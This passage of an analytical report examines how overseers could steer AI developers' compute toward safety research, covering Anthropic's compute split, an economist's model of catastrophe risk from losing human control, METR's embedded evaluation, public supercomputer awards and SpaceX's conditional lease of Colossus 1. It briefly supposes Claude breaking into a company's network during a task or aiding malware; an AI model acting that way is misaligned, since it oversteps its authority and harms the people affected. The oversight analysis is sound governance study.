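| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Serving paying customers accounted for at most 44 per cent of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 per cent a year later. Compute spending on those customers grew to 2.3 times its earlier level, while all other compute spending grew fivefold, from $1.31 billion to $6.57 billion.

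The last line of the table, which matters most to an overseer, combines training runs, safety experiments and staff use of Claude. According to the filing, as quoted by Gan, Anthropic plans and assesses its single pool of compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". This helps explain why the 6 per cent had to be based on best-effort labels, since a company that does not plan its compute by workload has to reconstruct the split afterwards.

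Combining the two disclosures gives a rough estimate of $360 million for safety compute over six months (6 per cent of $5.93 billion), or 4 per cent of Anthropic's total compute bill. If the July week was typical, an earmark for safety would have required extra spending only if it exceeded about $370 million over that half-year. That is well below the earlier figure of $570 million, which assumed that safety took 6 per cent of the whole bill. The two figures differ only because they apply the 6 per cent to different totals, and an overseer would have to decide which total to use before setting any minimum.

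The filing also bears on how much a threat to withdraw compute would hurt. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve customers and took in $16.29 billion in revenue, nearly $7 for each dollar. It still used most of its compute for other purposes, even though customers wanted more. Gan infers that Anthropic values another unit of research compute more than the revenue it would bring in from customers, partly because research keeps the company ahead of rivals. The $7 is an average, and the next unit might earn less. Even so, a supplier whose chips Anthropic could not quickly replace would have a lot of leverage over it.

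### Proposals for a minimum share

Several proposals would set a minimum share for safety. Gan cites a 2024 article in Science by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, which called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would have been about $2 billion. That is more than five times the amount the July estimate implies, although the article's proposal covers whole budgets, including salaries, and a wider range of work.

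The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, published a more detailed scheme, *How to Pace the US Frontier*, in August 2026. According to Gan's summary, the scheme would require developers to give minimum shares of their compute to customers and to transparent safety research, limit which model they may use to do their research, and set a monthly ceiling on risk.

Together, the two minimums cap the share of compute left for capability research. Hypothetically, if the rules required 45 per cent for customers and 15 per cent for safety, no more than 40 per cent could go to capability. This prevents a developer from getting around an earmark by shifting its own compute out of safety, because doing so would break the rule.

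The limit on the research model addresses a gap in compute shares, since a stronger model does research faster on the same chips. Gan assumes that research on the same compute is ten times as fast at the end of the period he studies as at the start, so a developer could obey a 40 per cent cap throughout and still do research much faster. But enforcing the limit would require checking which model the company's own researchers use, which is at least as hard to see from outside as the split of compute.

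Any such rule needs a definition of safety research, and proposals differ on that. The AI Futures Project asks for safety research that is transparent, presumably meaning that outsiders can examine it. Under the IFP proposal to redirect resources once AI automates enough research, work that makes society more resilient would also count, perhaps including better defences against cyberattack. The same company could therefore meet one standard and fail the other.

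### Who should give up the compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built his model to work out whether extra safety compute should come from serving customers or from capability research. It follows one developer through a "takeoff period", in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. This takes 18 months at full speed, with the 50/5/45 split of compute kept throughout.

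Capability, F, advances at the rate φ(F) × (xK)^½, where x is the share of compute used for capability research, K is the total stock of compute and φ(F) grows as the models improve. Because of the square root, halving x slows progress to about 71 per cent of its former pace. K also doubles every six months, so halving x delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months.

Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate σ × (½ + ½√(s/0.05)), where s is safety's share of compute and σ is the knowledge gained per month at the starting share of 5 per cent. At that share, half of the learning would happen even if the developer dedicated no compute to safety, for instance through studying models already in use. Doubling the share to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

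The chance of permanently losing human control over AI in any month is [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S), where F is the model's capability and S is the developer's safety knowledge. The first term in the brackets is the risk from having a model of that capability for another month, and the second is the risk from each step up in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both, and because it lasts, whatever the developer learns early lowers the risk for the rest of the period.

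A regulator then chooses the shares that make catastrophe least likely, subject to two limits. No capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, a limit that represents the threat of a rival overtaking. Customers may lose no more than a set amount of service, which in the main case is 11.5 per cent of what they would have received over the 18 months.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
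|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Customers give up compute, fixed shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers give up compute, mostly early on | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Capability research gives up compute, fixed shares* | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

*Applies if customers could not use the compute that capability research releases at the end of the period.

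Using safety compute early helps a great deal. Compute is scarce and models are weaker at that stage, so customers lose little when safety gets a larger share, and nearly all of the danger is still to come. The best plan Gan found with a finer schedule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 per cent.

Whether safety compute should come from customers or from capability research depends on how many of the research chips customers could use once the system is finished. Taking compute from research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. At the allocation in the table's second row, another unit of safety compute reduces the danger by 25 per cent more if it comes from research than if it comes from customers. But slower research also delays the finished system, and the research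 chips are not free until it arrives. If customers could use all of those chips immediately, they would lose a lot from the delay, and it is better to take the compute from customers. If they could use none of them, the delay matters little and research should contribute. The two options break even when customers would get 63.5 per cent of compute after the period ends.

Gan then compares the model with Anthropic's accounts. In the model, if capability research starts with more than 64 per cent of compute, it should give up some of it, however much compute customers can use later. He reads Anthropic's filing as showing that at least 73 per cent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. He concludes that, on those accounts, extra safety compute should come from capability research.

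The breakdown in Tom's Hardware makes that conclusion less certain. Gan's 73 per cent includes free users, who would count as customers in the model. Excluding them leaves between 66 and 73 per cent, depending on how much free use there was. Also excluding safety work, at the July rate of 6 per cent, leaves 62 to 69 per cent, and part of that is the staff's internal use of Claude, which may not be research. Gan's dividing line falls within that range, and he accepts that the true share could be below 64 per cent. Even with the best public accounts in the industry, an overseer therefore could not tell which side of the line Anthropic falls on.

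The answer also depends on how quickly the value of extra service to customers declines. Gan's main case values service by the square root of its quantity. If the value of extra service falls faster, as with the fourth root, research should contribute even when customers could use every freed chip. If it falls more slowly, as with the three-quarter power, customers should give up all of the extra compute whether or not they could use every freed chip. Slowing research reduces danger more than taking compute from customers only if safety research is fairly productive. When Gan cut that productivity below about 16 per cent of his main assumption, taking compute from customers reduced danger more, because the extra months of exposure to dangerous models outweighed the extra learning.

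The probabilities follow from assumptions and are not estimates. Gan took the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance to 40 per cent, in line with another of the group's judgements. Starting from 25 per cent instead does not change which source the safety compute should come from, but the best plan that takes it from customers then lowers the chance to 14 per cent, a drop of 11 points instead of 24. The comparison between sources of compute is therefore more reliable than any claim about how much a given share would reduce the risk.

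Gan's regulator also has advantages that no real overseer has. It sees how the developer uses its compute and can enforce the shares it sets, and the developer has no aims of its own that might lead it to resist.

### When safety research also speeds up capability

Regulators would have to commit to a rule before they knew how well safety research worked. To measure how much this uncertainty worsens outcomes, Gan set up 13 versions of the technology. In some, safety research is much less productive. In others, its lessons only partly carry over to stronger models, or danger continues after the period ends. Three versions include capability spillover, where safety work also makes models more capable. He then found the single rule that did least badly in the worst case and compared it in each version with the rule a fully informed regulator would choose.

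| What turns out to be true | Chance of catastrophe under the fixed rule | Excess over the informed choice |
|---|---|---|
| The main assumptions | 58.1% | 0 points |
| Safety research is half as productive | 88.4% | 0 points |
| Danger continues after the period ends | 99.3% | 0 points |
| Safety work also advances capability | 58.7% | 5.4 points |
| Safety work advances capability and gets more productive as compute grows | 36.2% | 5.9 points |

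These figures apply to the main service limit if customers can use all the freed compute. The fixed rule gives 50 per cent of compute to capability research and 14.5 per cent to safety. For every service limit and assumption about freed compute that Gan tried, ignorance of anything other than spillover led to a loss of less than 0.3 points.

This is because most of these uncertainties affect how much good safety research does, but not how much of it the regulator can get. If safety research turns out to be half as productive, the outlook is much worse, but the best response is still to get as much as the service limit allows. The regulator can work out that amount in advance.

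Gan assumes that safety research has some spillover, so that a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. Raising safety's share from 5 to 14.5 per cent then adds the equivalent of 1.9 points to capability research and speeds up progress by nearly 2 per cent. Customers get better models and the freed chips sooner, which makes up for some of the service they gave up. An informed regulator would use that slack for still more safety research. A regulator who had to fix the shares beforehand could not count on the slack and would leave 5 or 6 points of protection unused.

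Under the fixed rule in this model, spillover raises the chance of catastrophe only from 58.1 to 58.7 per cent, so the main loss is a missed opportunity. This result depends on Gan's assumptions that capability reaches the same endpoint in every case and that rivals do not react. In a race where more capable systems are harder to make safe, as in the model by Jensen and colleagues, the same spillover could do real harm. Both models imply that the overseer ought to find out how large the spillover is.

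According to Gan, learning whether safety work advances capability would be more useful to a regulator than learning whether safety research is productive. That spillover is also the hardest thing for outsiders to measure. It would show up in the mixed work that Anthropic had to classify as either safety or capability, and judging what such work contributes requires access to the experiments.

### Letting inspectors in

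On 29 September 2026 the White House published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with six AI and chip companies. As Gan describes it, the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how far the models pursue the goals people intend. Internal teams make sure the controls work, independent auditors assess them, and a committee of each company's board oversees the results. The accord does not set an amount of compute for safety research or specify who should give any up. A company with sound controls could therefore get a good audit report while using almost no compute for safety research.

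Outside reviewers can find errors when a company lets them see enough. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". METR, which had received material that Anthropic did not publish, pointed out the mistake and criticised the survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

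METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests, and said that Anthropic's report did not support the conclusion by itself. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version and wrote a second review to cover the changes. One wrongly counted answer is a small error, but the 6 per cent estimate depends on labelling done inside the same company, and METR's review gives no assurance about that labelling because it covered a different document.

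In September, Anthropic proposed having evaluators from several organisations work inside the company to verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the compute split. With that access, they could test the 6 per cent figure properly by choosing the week themselves, labelling a random sample of jobs without seeing Anthropic's labels, and reporting how much of the compute was mixed work.

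Evaluators can only report what they find, so someone else would have to act on a bad result. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the registration statement as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if developers coordinate on pace, which implies that it does not plan to change the split much on its own. A compute supplier could impose consequences by making a lease depend on the evaluators' continued access or on their findings. Either way, the supplier would not have to inspect the developer itself.

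The first substantial outside findings came this autumn. According to a summary by Globaia, METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October, using internal data, test scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. METR began before Anthropic published its September plan, so its work may have been a separate arrangement. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported on 5 November that an independent monitoring group, evidently METR, had found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

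METR's best guess was that AI's help to researchers accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up in October, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. If that is right, a rule that only set minimum shares of compute could have left most of the speed-up in place. The AI Futures Project's limit on the model that researchers may use would affect that speed-up directly. To enforce such a limit, an overseer would need the kind of evidence that METR had from interviews and internal data.

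## Public supercomputers awarded to named projects

METR could examine Anthropic's research only because Anthropic gave it access. A government that lends time on its own supercomputer can see how much each recipient uses and when without asking permission, because the work runs on its machines. But it can't see the recipient's other chips, which may be free for other work while the supercomputer runs the named project.

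The United States and Britain both run programmes of this kind. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began in January 2024 as a pilot led by the National Science Foundation, the American government's main funder of basic research. It combines machines at federally funded centres with services that companies contribute. The pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* (2026). Congress has not given it permanent legal status.

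Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is more centralised. Its £250 million first stage paid for two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge (Salmon, *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, 2026). Isambard-AI is much larger, with 5,448 Nvidia chips.

### Choosing the projects

Researchers at American universities, non-profits and government agencies can apply to NAIRR. Start-ups and small businesses with federal grants can also apply, according to a federal supercomputing centre's notice, ALCF's *NAIRR Program*. Applicants describe their project in at most three pages, and at least two reviewers judge it. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists criteria that include fit with the programme's focus areas, feasibility, the team's experience and its need for the resources. A committee with a representative from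 every supplier then matches the project to particular machines and may change the amount of resources.

Reviewers look closely at whether the amount requested fits the project. Michael and Middelkoop (2025) give sample requests in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. In one they rate as excellent, the team plans 200 training runs and cites earlier work in which a run took about 500 GPU-hours (one chip running for an hour is one GPU-hour). On that basis, the team requests 50,000 GPU-hours on one machine and 25,000 hours on Intel chips at another centre.

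In a weaker sample, the team asks for 18,000 hours on four-GPU nodes, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The experiments it describes took between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours, but it doesn't state how many it will run. Checking the arithmetic makes it harder for a team to request far more than its project needs and use the surplus elsewhere, but it can't show whether the team will run the project it described.

Britain divides its awards into routes by size and type of applicant. The figures below come from Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* and from calls by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. Those for start-ups come from *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* (2026), a press release from DSIT, the British technology department. The last column shows how many chips each award would keep in continuous use.

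| Route | Who may apply | GPU-hours | Period | Chips kept busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, industry and other British organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | 5 |
| Rapid Access | British small and medium-sized businesses | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | 9 |
| AI Open Access | Anyone whose project fits the scientific priority areas | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 6 to 320 |
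| Sovereign AI | British start-ups chosen by a state investment fund | Up to 1 million | Not stated | 114 over a year |

The largest of these awards, about 1.4 million GPU-hours, would take up about 6 per cent of Isambard-AI for six months. That is a large allocation for a university group, but a developer with a cluster of 20,000 H100s uses as many GPU-hours in three days.

### What the operator can see

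A supercomputer's job scheduler normally records which account submitted each job, how many chips it used, and when it started and stopped. The operator can use these records to enforce a compute limit exactly. Projects under AI Open Access have usage quotas throughout their term, so a team can't save up its hours and use a large part of the machine at the end. Operators may also be able to infer the broad type of work from signs visible outside the job, but they can't tell from the scheduler's records whether a training run belongs to the project in the proposal.

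For Innovator, another British route, UKRI expects applicants to have used a smaller award first, and otherwise treats the first month as a trial. It holds back most of the award until the team has proved that its intended use is "feasible and scalable". A team might do so by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours in that month, according to Startup Mag's unofficial summary of the rules. Any job that kept 14 chips busy for a month would reach that figure, so meeting this threshold would show that the team can use the machine but little about what the team uses it for.

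Releasing the hours in stages is still useful. The operator keeps the remaining hours until it is satisfied, and if it refuses a team, it can give those hours to someone else, an option Svensson's aid donors lacked. The same stages could help enforce a condition on what the hours are used for if UKRI also asked to see what the team had run.

NAIRR learns how its resources are used mainly from the teams that receive them. Teams must finish within 12 months, submit brief progress reports and a final report, and make their results public. The programme publishes each award with the lead researcher's name, the project's abstract and the resources allocated, so outsiders can compare the abstract with the published work. A paper shows that a team did at least some of what it proposed, but not whether the work took 50,000 GPU-hours or 5,000. The slides for applicants mention no inspection of jobs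 and no penalty for departing from the proposal, though each computing centre may have stricter terms.

Spot checks would help confirm that projects use public compute as intended. Heim and Anderljung (2022), both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggested them in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, while a federal task force was still designing the programme. Under their scheme, teams with little compute would describe their plans, sign a code of conduct and face occasional checks on their use. Teams with a lot of compute would go through a longer review, and the programme could require external audits or attempts by outsiders to make the model misbehave.

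Heim and Anderljung proposed setting the thresholds as a fraction of the compute used in the final training runs of the most advanced models, because researchers commonly report that figure. But a project's allocation also covers experiments and failed runs, which Denain and Wu's estimates suggest can take far more compute than the final run. Comparing a whole allocation with another model's final run would therefore put many projects in a stricter tier than their own final models warrant. Heim and Anderljung also wanted thresholds to vary by field, since the best protein-folding models need much less compute than the best language models.

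A public centre could probably check its users' work more closely than a commercial cloud company could. Most of its users intend to publish, so they have less reason to object if staff pick a few jobs at random, ask for the code and compare it with the proposal. The centre would have to pay for staff who understand the research, and a team could still use its own machines for anything it wanted to hide.

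### Recipients with and without other compute

An award can free only the compute that the recipient would have put into the same project without it, as the grant model showed. That makes the recipient's own plans as important as the size of the award. Suppose a government gives 1 million GPU-hours to each of three recipients, with invented figures for what each had planned to spend on the project:

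| Recipient | Own GPU-hours planned for the project | Least that the award adds | Share of the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | 20,000 | 980,000 | 98% |
| Start-up | 400,000 | 600,000 | 60% |
| Large developer | 3,000,000 | 0 | 0% |

Even if the university group moved all of its own hours to other work, the project would still gain almost the whole award. The large developer could run a third of its project on the government's machine, comply with every term, and use the million hours it saved for any other purpose. The operator's logs would look the same in all three cases.

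Real university groups have some other sources of compute. According to Salmon, a report that the British government commissioned from the consultancy Technopolis found that national facilities supply just under a third of the compute academics use. The report also found that almost half of all users rely on local or private clusters. Its survey probably overstates the national share, because Technopolis invited responses in a way that favoured people who already use national facilities. Universities might also spend less on their own clusters once a free national one is available, which would be a slower form of the same leak. Even so, a single group seldom has hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours to withdraw from a project, so most of a large award should add to the compute the project would otherwise have had.

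NAIRR's selection criteria affect additionality in opposite directions. Reviewers consider whether a team needs what the programme offers, which could favour teams with no other source of compute. But need can also be technical. In the excellent sample request, the team asks for recent Nvidia chips because its method requires them, and does not say what else it could use. Reviewers also look for experience at a similar scale, which is easier to show for a team that already has a lot of compute. For teams that lack this experience, NAIRR offers small start-up awards of up to three months, decided within two weeks, so that they can run their first tests on public machines. Gateway awards serve the same purpose in Britain.

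Rules on who may apply probably matter more than either criterion. NAIRR's ordinary eligibility rules exclude the companies most able to shift their own compute, because the leading AI developers are neither universities nor small businesses with federal grants. Officials can check eligibility from company records, without access to anyone's machines. Britain's Rapid Access route also has a size limit. Isambard's description of AI Open Access lists no such limit, so a company with its own large clusters could apply there if its project fitted the priorities.

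### When the recipient is a company

Britain has begun to give larger amounts of compute to firms. In April 2026 its £500 million Sovereign AI fund, which invests in British start-ups, awarded AIRR compute to six of them (Computer Weekly, *UK’s Sovereign AI supports supercomputing and drug discovery AI startups*). Their work ranges from biological models to AI for national security. The fund also agreed a right of first refusal with some of them, which gives it an early claim to invest when they next raise money.

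The government wants these companies to grow and stay in Britain, and for that purpose it matters little whether the compute goes to the stated project. If a start-up uses the supercomputer for one model and its own money for another, that may serve the fund's aim just as well. Leakage becomes a problem when the government cares about the type of work, as it would if it gave compute for safety research. An investment right wouldn't help with that, because it gives the government a share in the company's success whatever the company works on.

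Other governments also support companies in this way. The European Union's AI Factories, built around its public supercomputers, give start-ups and small firms access to compute. The IndiaAI Mission subsidises chips that private cloud companies own and rent out, and in 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam to build a large language model for India. Under this kind of subsidy, the government must get usage records from the cloud company. A start-up whose main business is the model it has promised to build has fewer other projects to which it could move its own compute, but this changes as it grows and starts to sell other products.

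### What evaluators have measured

Britain has published an evaluation of AIRR's early operation by the consultancy London Economics. Salmon reports that 43 universities ran 414 projects and that the vast majority of users surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. About two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services. These answers show that users found the machines useful, but recipients who want more compute have a reason to answer positively. The results Salmon reports also do not show what users would have done without the award.

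A companion report estimates that public spending on AI compute more broadly returns £6 for every £1. This estimate depends on how much of the work would have gone ahead without that spending.

Salmon mentions no audit that compared the jobs teams ran with the projects they had proposed, which is the evidence an overseer would most want. The records needed for a basic audit should exist. An auditor could take a sample of finished projects, compare the logged hours with the amounts in the proposals, and ask each team for the code behind its largest jobs. To measure how much of the work depended on the awards, the auditor could also check whether teams that narrowly missed one did the work on other machines.

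Such an audit would matter more now than in the programme's first phase, when the machines had room for everyone who applied. London Economics found that capacity was starting to constrain demand as the programme made further awards, especially through Sovereign AI. When a machine is full, other teams lose the hours spent on work the recipient would have done anyway.

### Access to models as well as chips

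Heim and Anderljung argued in 2022 that a national programme should also give researchers access to finished models. Training the most advanced models already cost far more than a university could afford. They cited an estimate of $9 million to $23 million for PaLM, a Google language model of that year. Studying an existing model costs far less. They estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had used at most 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), with answers of similar length, which would have cost about $24 at OpenAI's prices.

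They also expected companies to stop letting outsiders download their best models, so that researchers would have to query them through an application programming interface (API). They therefore recommended that NAIRR build a platform for such queries and let researchers spend their compute budgets on it, even when another organisation hosted the model. NAIRR could expect anyone who trained a model on its chips to make the model available there, and could pay companies to take part. It could also give government agencies compute or data in return for access to their models.

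They thought getting companies to agree would be the hardest part. The NAIRR pilot now lists Anthropic and OpenAI among its suppliers. One of Michael and Middelkoop's sample requests is for about $16,000 of OpenAI tokens over a year, to run a public data service with around a million users a month.

An overseer can monitor the use of a model through an API more closely than the use of time on a chip, because the host receives the text of each query and can often tell from it whether a researcher is testing for bias or producing political propaganda. Heim and Anderljung wanted the platform to monitor for such misuse and to require a separate application for the models most open to it. A grant of queries is also harder to divert, since the recipient can't use it to run its own training job. But if the data service would otherwise have bought the tokens itself, the grant frees $16,000 for it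 to spend on anything.

The arrangement also gives the model companies some influence over who studies their models. Every supplier has a representative on the committee that matches projects to resources. Only applicants who limit their requests to government-funded resources can ask to keep their proposals hidden from private suppliers, so a team that wants OpenAI credits to look for faults in an OpenAI model can't. Heim and Anderljung had hoped that outside scrutiny would increase public trust in companies' claims about their models. That scrutiny would be more convincing if the companies had no part in matching these projects to resources.

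## SpaceX's lease of the Colossus data centre to Anthropic

A private landlord can set terms for the whole company that rents from it, as SpaceX seemed to do when it leased the Colossus data centre to Anthropic in May 2026. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote that SpaceX could take the chips back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Britain and the United States instead set terms for each project that uses their public supercomputers.

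Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, dates from 2024. Musk's AI company xAI trained the chatbot Grok there before moving its training to a larger site, Colossus 2. SpaceX acquired both sites when it took over xAI in February 2026. Anthropic was short of compute. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reports that the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80 times in the first quarter of 2026. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would lease all of Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of capacity.

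SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in the filing for its own share sale. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic used the new capacity to raise usage limits for its customers. Serving customers from the Memphis chips can free other chips for research, and nothing the two companies have published restricts what Anthropic does with either group.

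Musk announced the condition on X. He said he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. He said SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that took the right steps, and that it reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the posts.

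In the Fortune article *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, Roytburg (2026) pointed out that the condition was missing from the press release and might not be in the contract. Outsiders can't check, because SpaceX did not file the agreements with its prospectus. SpaceX told the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the law did not require it to.

### The right to leave without giving a reason

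On 28 May Musk said the lease was much shorter than people had assumed. He described a 180-day term with a right for either side to cancel on 90 days' notice, and wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term in case compute became very tight and it needed the chips back. He also promised Anthropic a reasonable time to leave.

Reporters read this in two ways. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* took him to mean that the right to cancel began after the 180 days, so the lease would have run until at least the end of January 2027. According to SpaceX's final prospectus, published in June, either side could give 90 days' notice after the first three months. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* adds those periods together to get Musk's six months. That reading fits the prospectus better, and it means either company could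 have ended the lease by early November 2026.

Neither left, because by then they had rewritten the deal. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, set the terms in SpaceX's June prospectus beside those in Anthropic's registration statement of 26 October:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Most that Anthropic would pay in total | About $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
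| End of the term | May 2029 | Some time in 2029 |
| Earliest notice to cancel | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |

The first agreement could therefore end in April 2027 or just after, and the second between late May and late June. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) found no report of a cancellation notice by 17 November. A few days earlier, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts had circulated on X, according to which the lease would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. On 18 November he told a New York Times conference that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, but according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*,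 neither company has announced such an order.

Once the fixed periods end, SpaceX can cancel the lease without giving a reason. It could do so because Claude had harmed humanity or because another tenant had offered more, even if the contract sets no conditions on Anthropic's conduct. Before then, SpaceX could end the lease over harm only if a contract term allowed it, and the published descriptions mention no such term. The October amendments may therefore have left Musk's condition without legal force until 2027. Even after that, Anthropic would keep the chips for three months after SpaceX gave notice, which is long enough for a large training run.

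### Who would decide, and from what evidence

Willison presumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm to humanity. SpaceX's structure supports this, since the company told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Musk would control the outcome of shareholder votes, including board elections. Nobody inside the company is therefore well placed to overrule him.

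Musk's condition also contains no standard that anyone else could apply. Claude might help a criminal write malicious software, break into a company's network while carrying out a task, or put many people out of work. Musk might count all or none of these as harm to humanity. The condition covers what the AI does, so it would not apply to a reckless training run at Anthropic until the resulting model had caused harm. It would also not cover most internal use that outsiders cannot see.

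Musk's opinion of Anthropic has also changed quickly. On 12 February he called its AI "misanthropic and evil", but by May SpaceX was leasing Anthropic a data centre. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80 per cent chance of still existing in two years and thought the main risk was that Musk would change his mind. Musk had based his favourable view on a week of conversations with Anthropic's staff. An overseer can learn a good deal from such conversations, particularly about whether people have thought about the risks, but Anthropic's staff chose what to tell Musk.

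Running the data centre would give SpaceX little evidence of harm. If Claude took part in a serious cyberattack, SpaceX, like everyone else, would probably learn of it from the victims, the police or Anthropic. The chips might show nothing unusual, since harmful and harmless requests use much the same computation. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* reports that Anthropic keeps ownership of its content, models and data under the agreements.

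Anthropic told investors in October that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously. SpaceX was enlarging the lease in the same period, so Musk presumably did not consider those incidents the kind of harm he had in mind.

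SpaceX could have chosen an event that an outsider can confirm as the trigger for taking back the chips, such as Anthropic ending six METR employees' access to its internal tools and systems. Anthropic would then know in advance exactly what would make it lose the chips.

### What withdrawal would cost each side

A landlord's threat to cut off a tenant's access is believable if the landlord can afford to carry it out. One customer supplied 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion, according to the company's report, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. Tesla Mag reports that SpaceX's AI division made an operating profit of $431 million that quarter, after a loss of almost $2.5 billion in the first quarter. At the full monthly fee of $3.1 billion, leaving the chips idle for one month would cost SpaceX several times that quarterly profit.

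SpaceX told the SEC in June that if the agreements ended, it could easily rent the capacity to others, given the shortage of advanced compute, or use it for its own models. But SpaceX was then arguing that its business did not depend heavily on Anthropic, because such dependence would have required it to file the contracts. The fee was also $1.25 billion a month at the time. Few companies could take over a lease at $3.1 billion a month, though Google and the start-up Reflection AI already rent from SpaceX.

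SpaceX might find it harder to use the chips itself. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into data transfer delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Another tenant could avoid the delays by running the site without connecting it to others.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued on a podcast in November that if data centres became scarce, SpaceX could use the exit clause to cancel the lease and offer Anthropic a new contract at two to three times the price, which Anthropic would have to accept. Musk replied that the clause works both ways and that SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became cheap, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report.

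SpaceX's leverage to enforce a conduct condition on Anthropic rises and falls with the price of compute, which has nothing to do with how dangerous Anthropic's models are. When chips are scarce, SpaceX can end the lease at little cost. When chips are plentiful, SpaceX would struggle to replace Anthropic as a tenant, while Anthropic could easily find other chips.

SpaceX currently has considerable leverage over Anthropic. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, reconfigured systems and slower service. That estimate predates the October amendments, so the cost is probably higher now. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $18.6 billion over six months, about twice what it spent on all its compute in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also warns in its registration statement that its other infrastructure might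 not make up for the loss of a large facility, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

Anthropic's other large suppliers have given up much of this power. Infobae reports that most of Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft can't be cancelled unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. If one of these companies wanted to make access depend on Anthropic's conduct, it would have to define the misconduct as such a breach when it signed the contract. SpaceX kept more of this power by signing a short fixed term, but this makes its income uncertain.

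### A landlord that competes with its tenant

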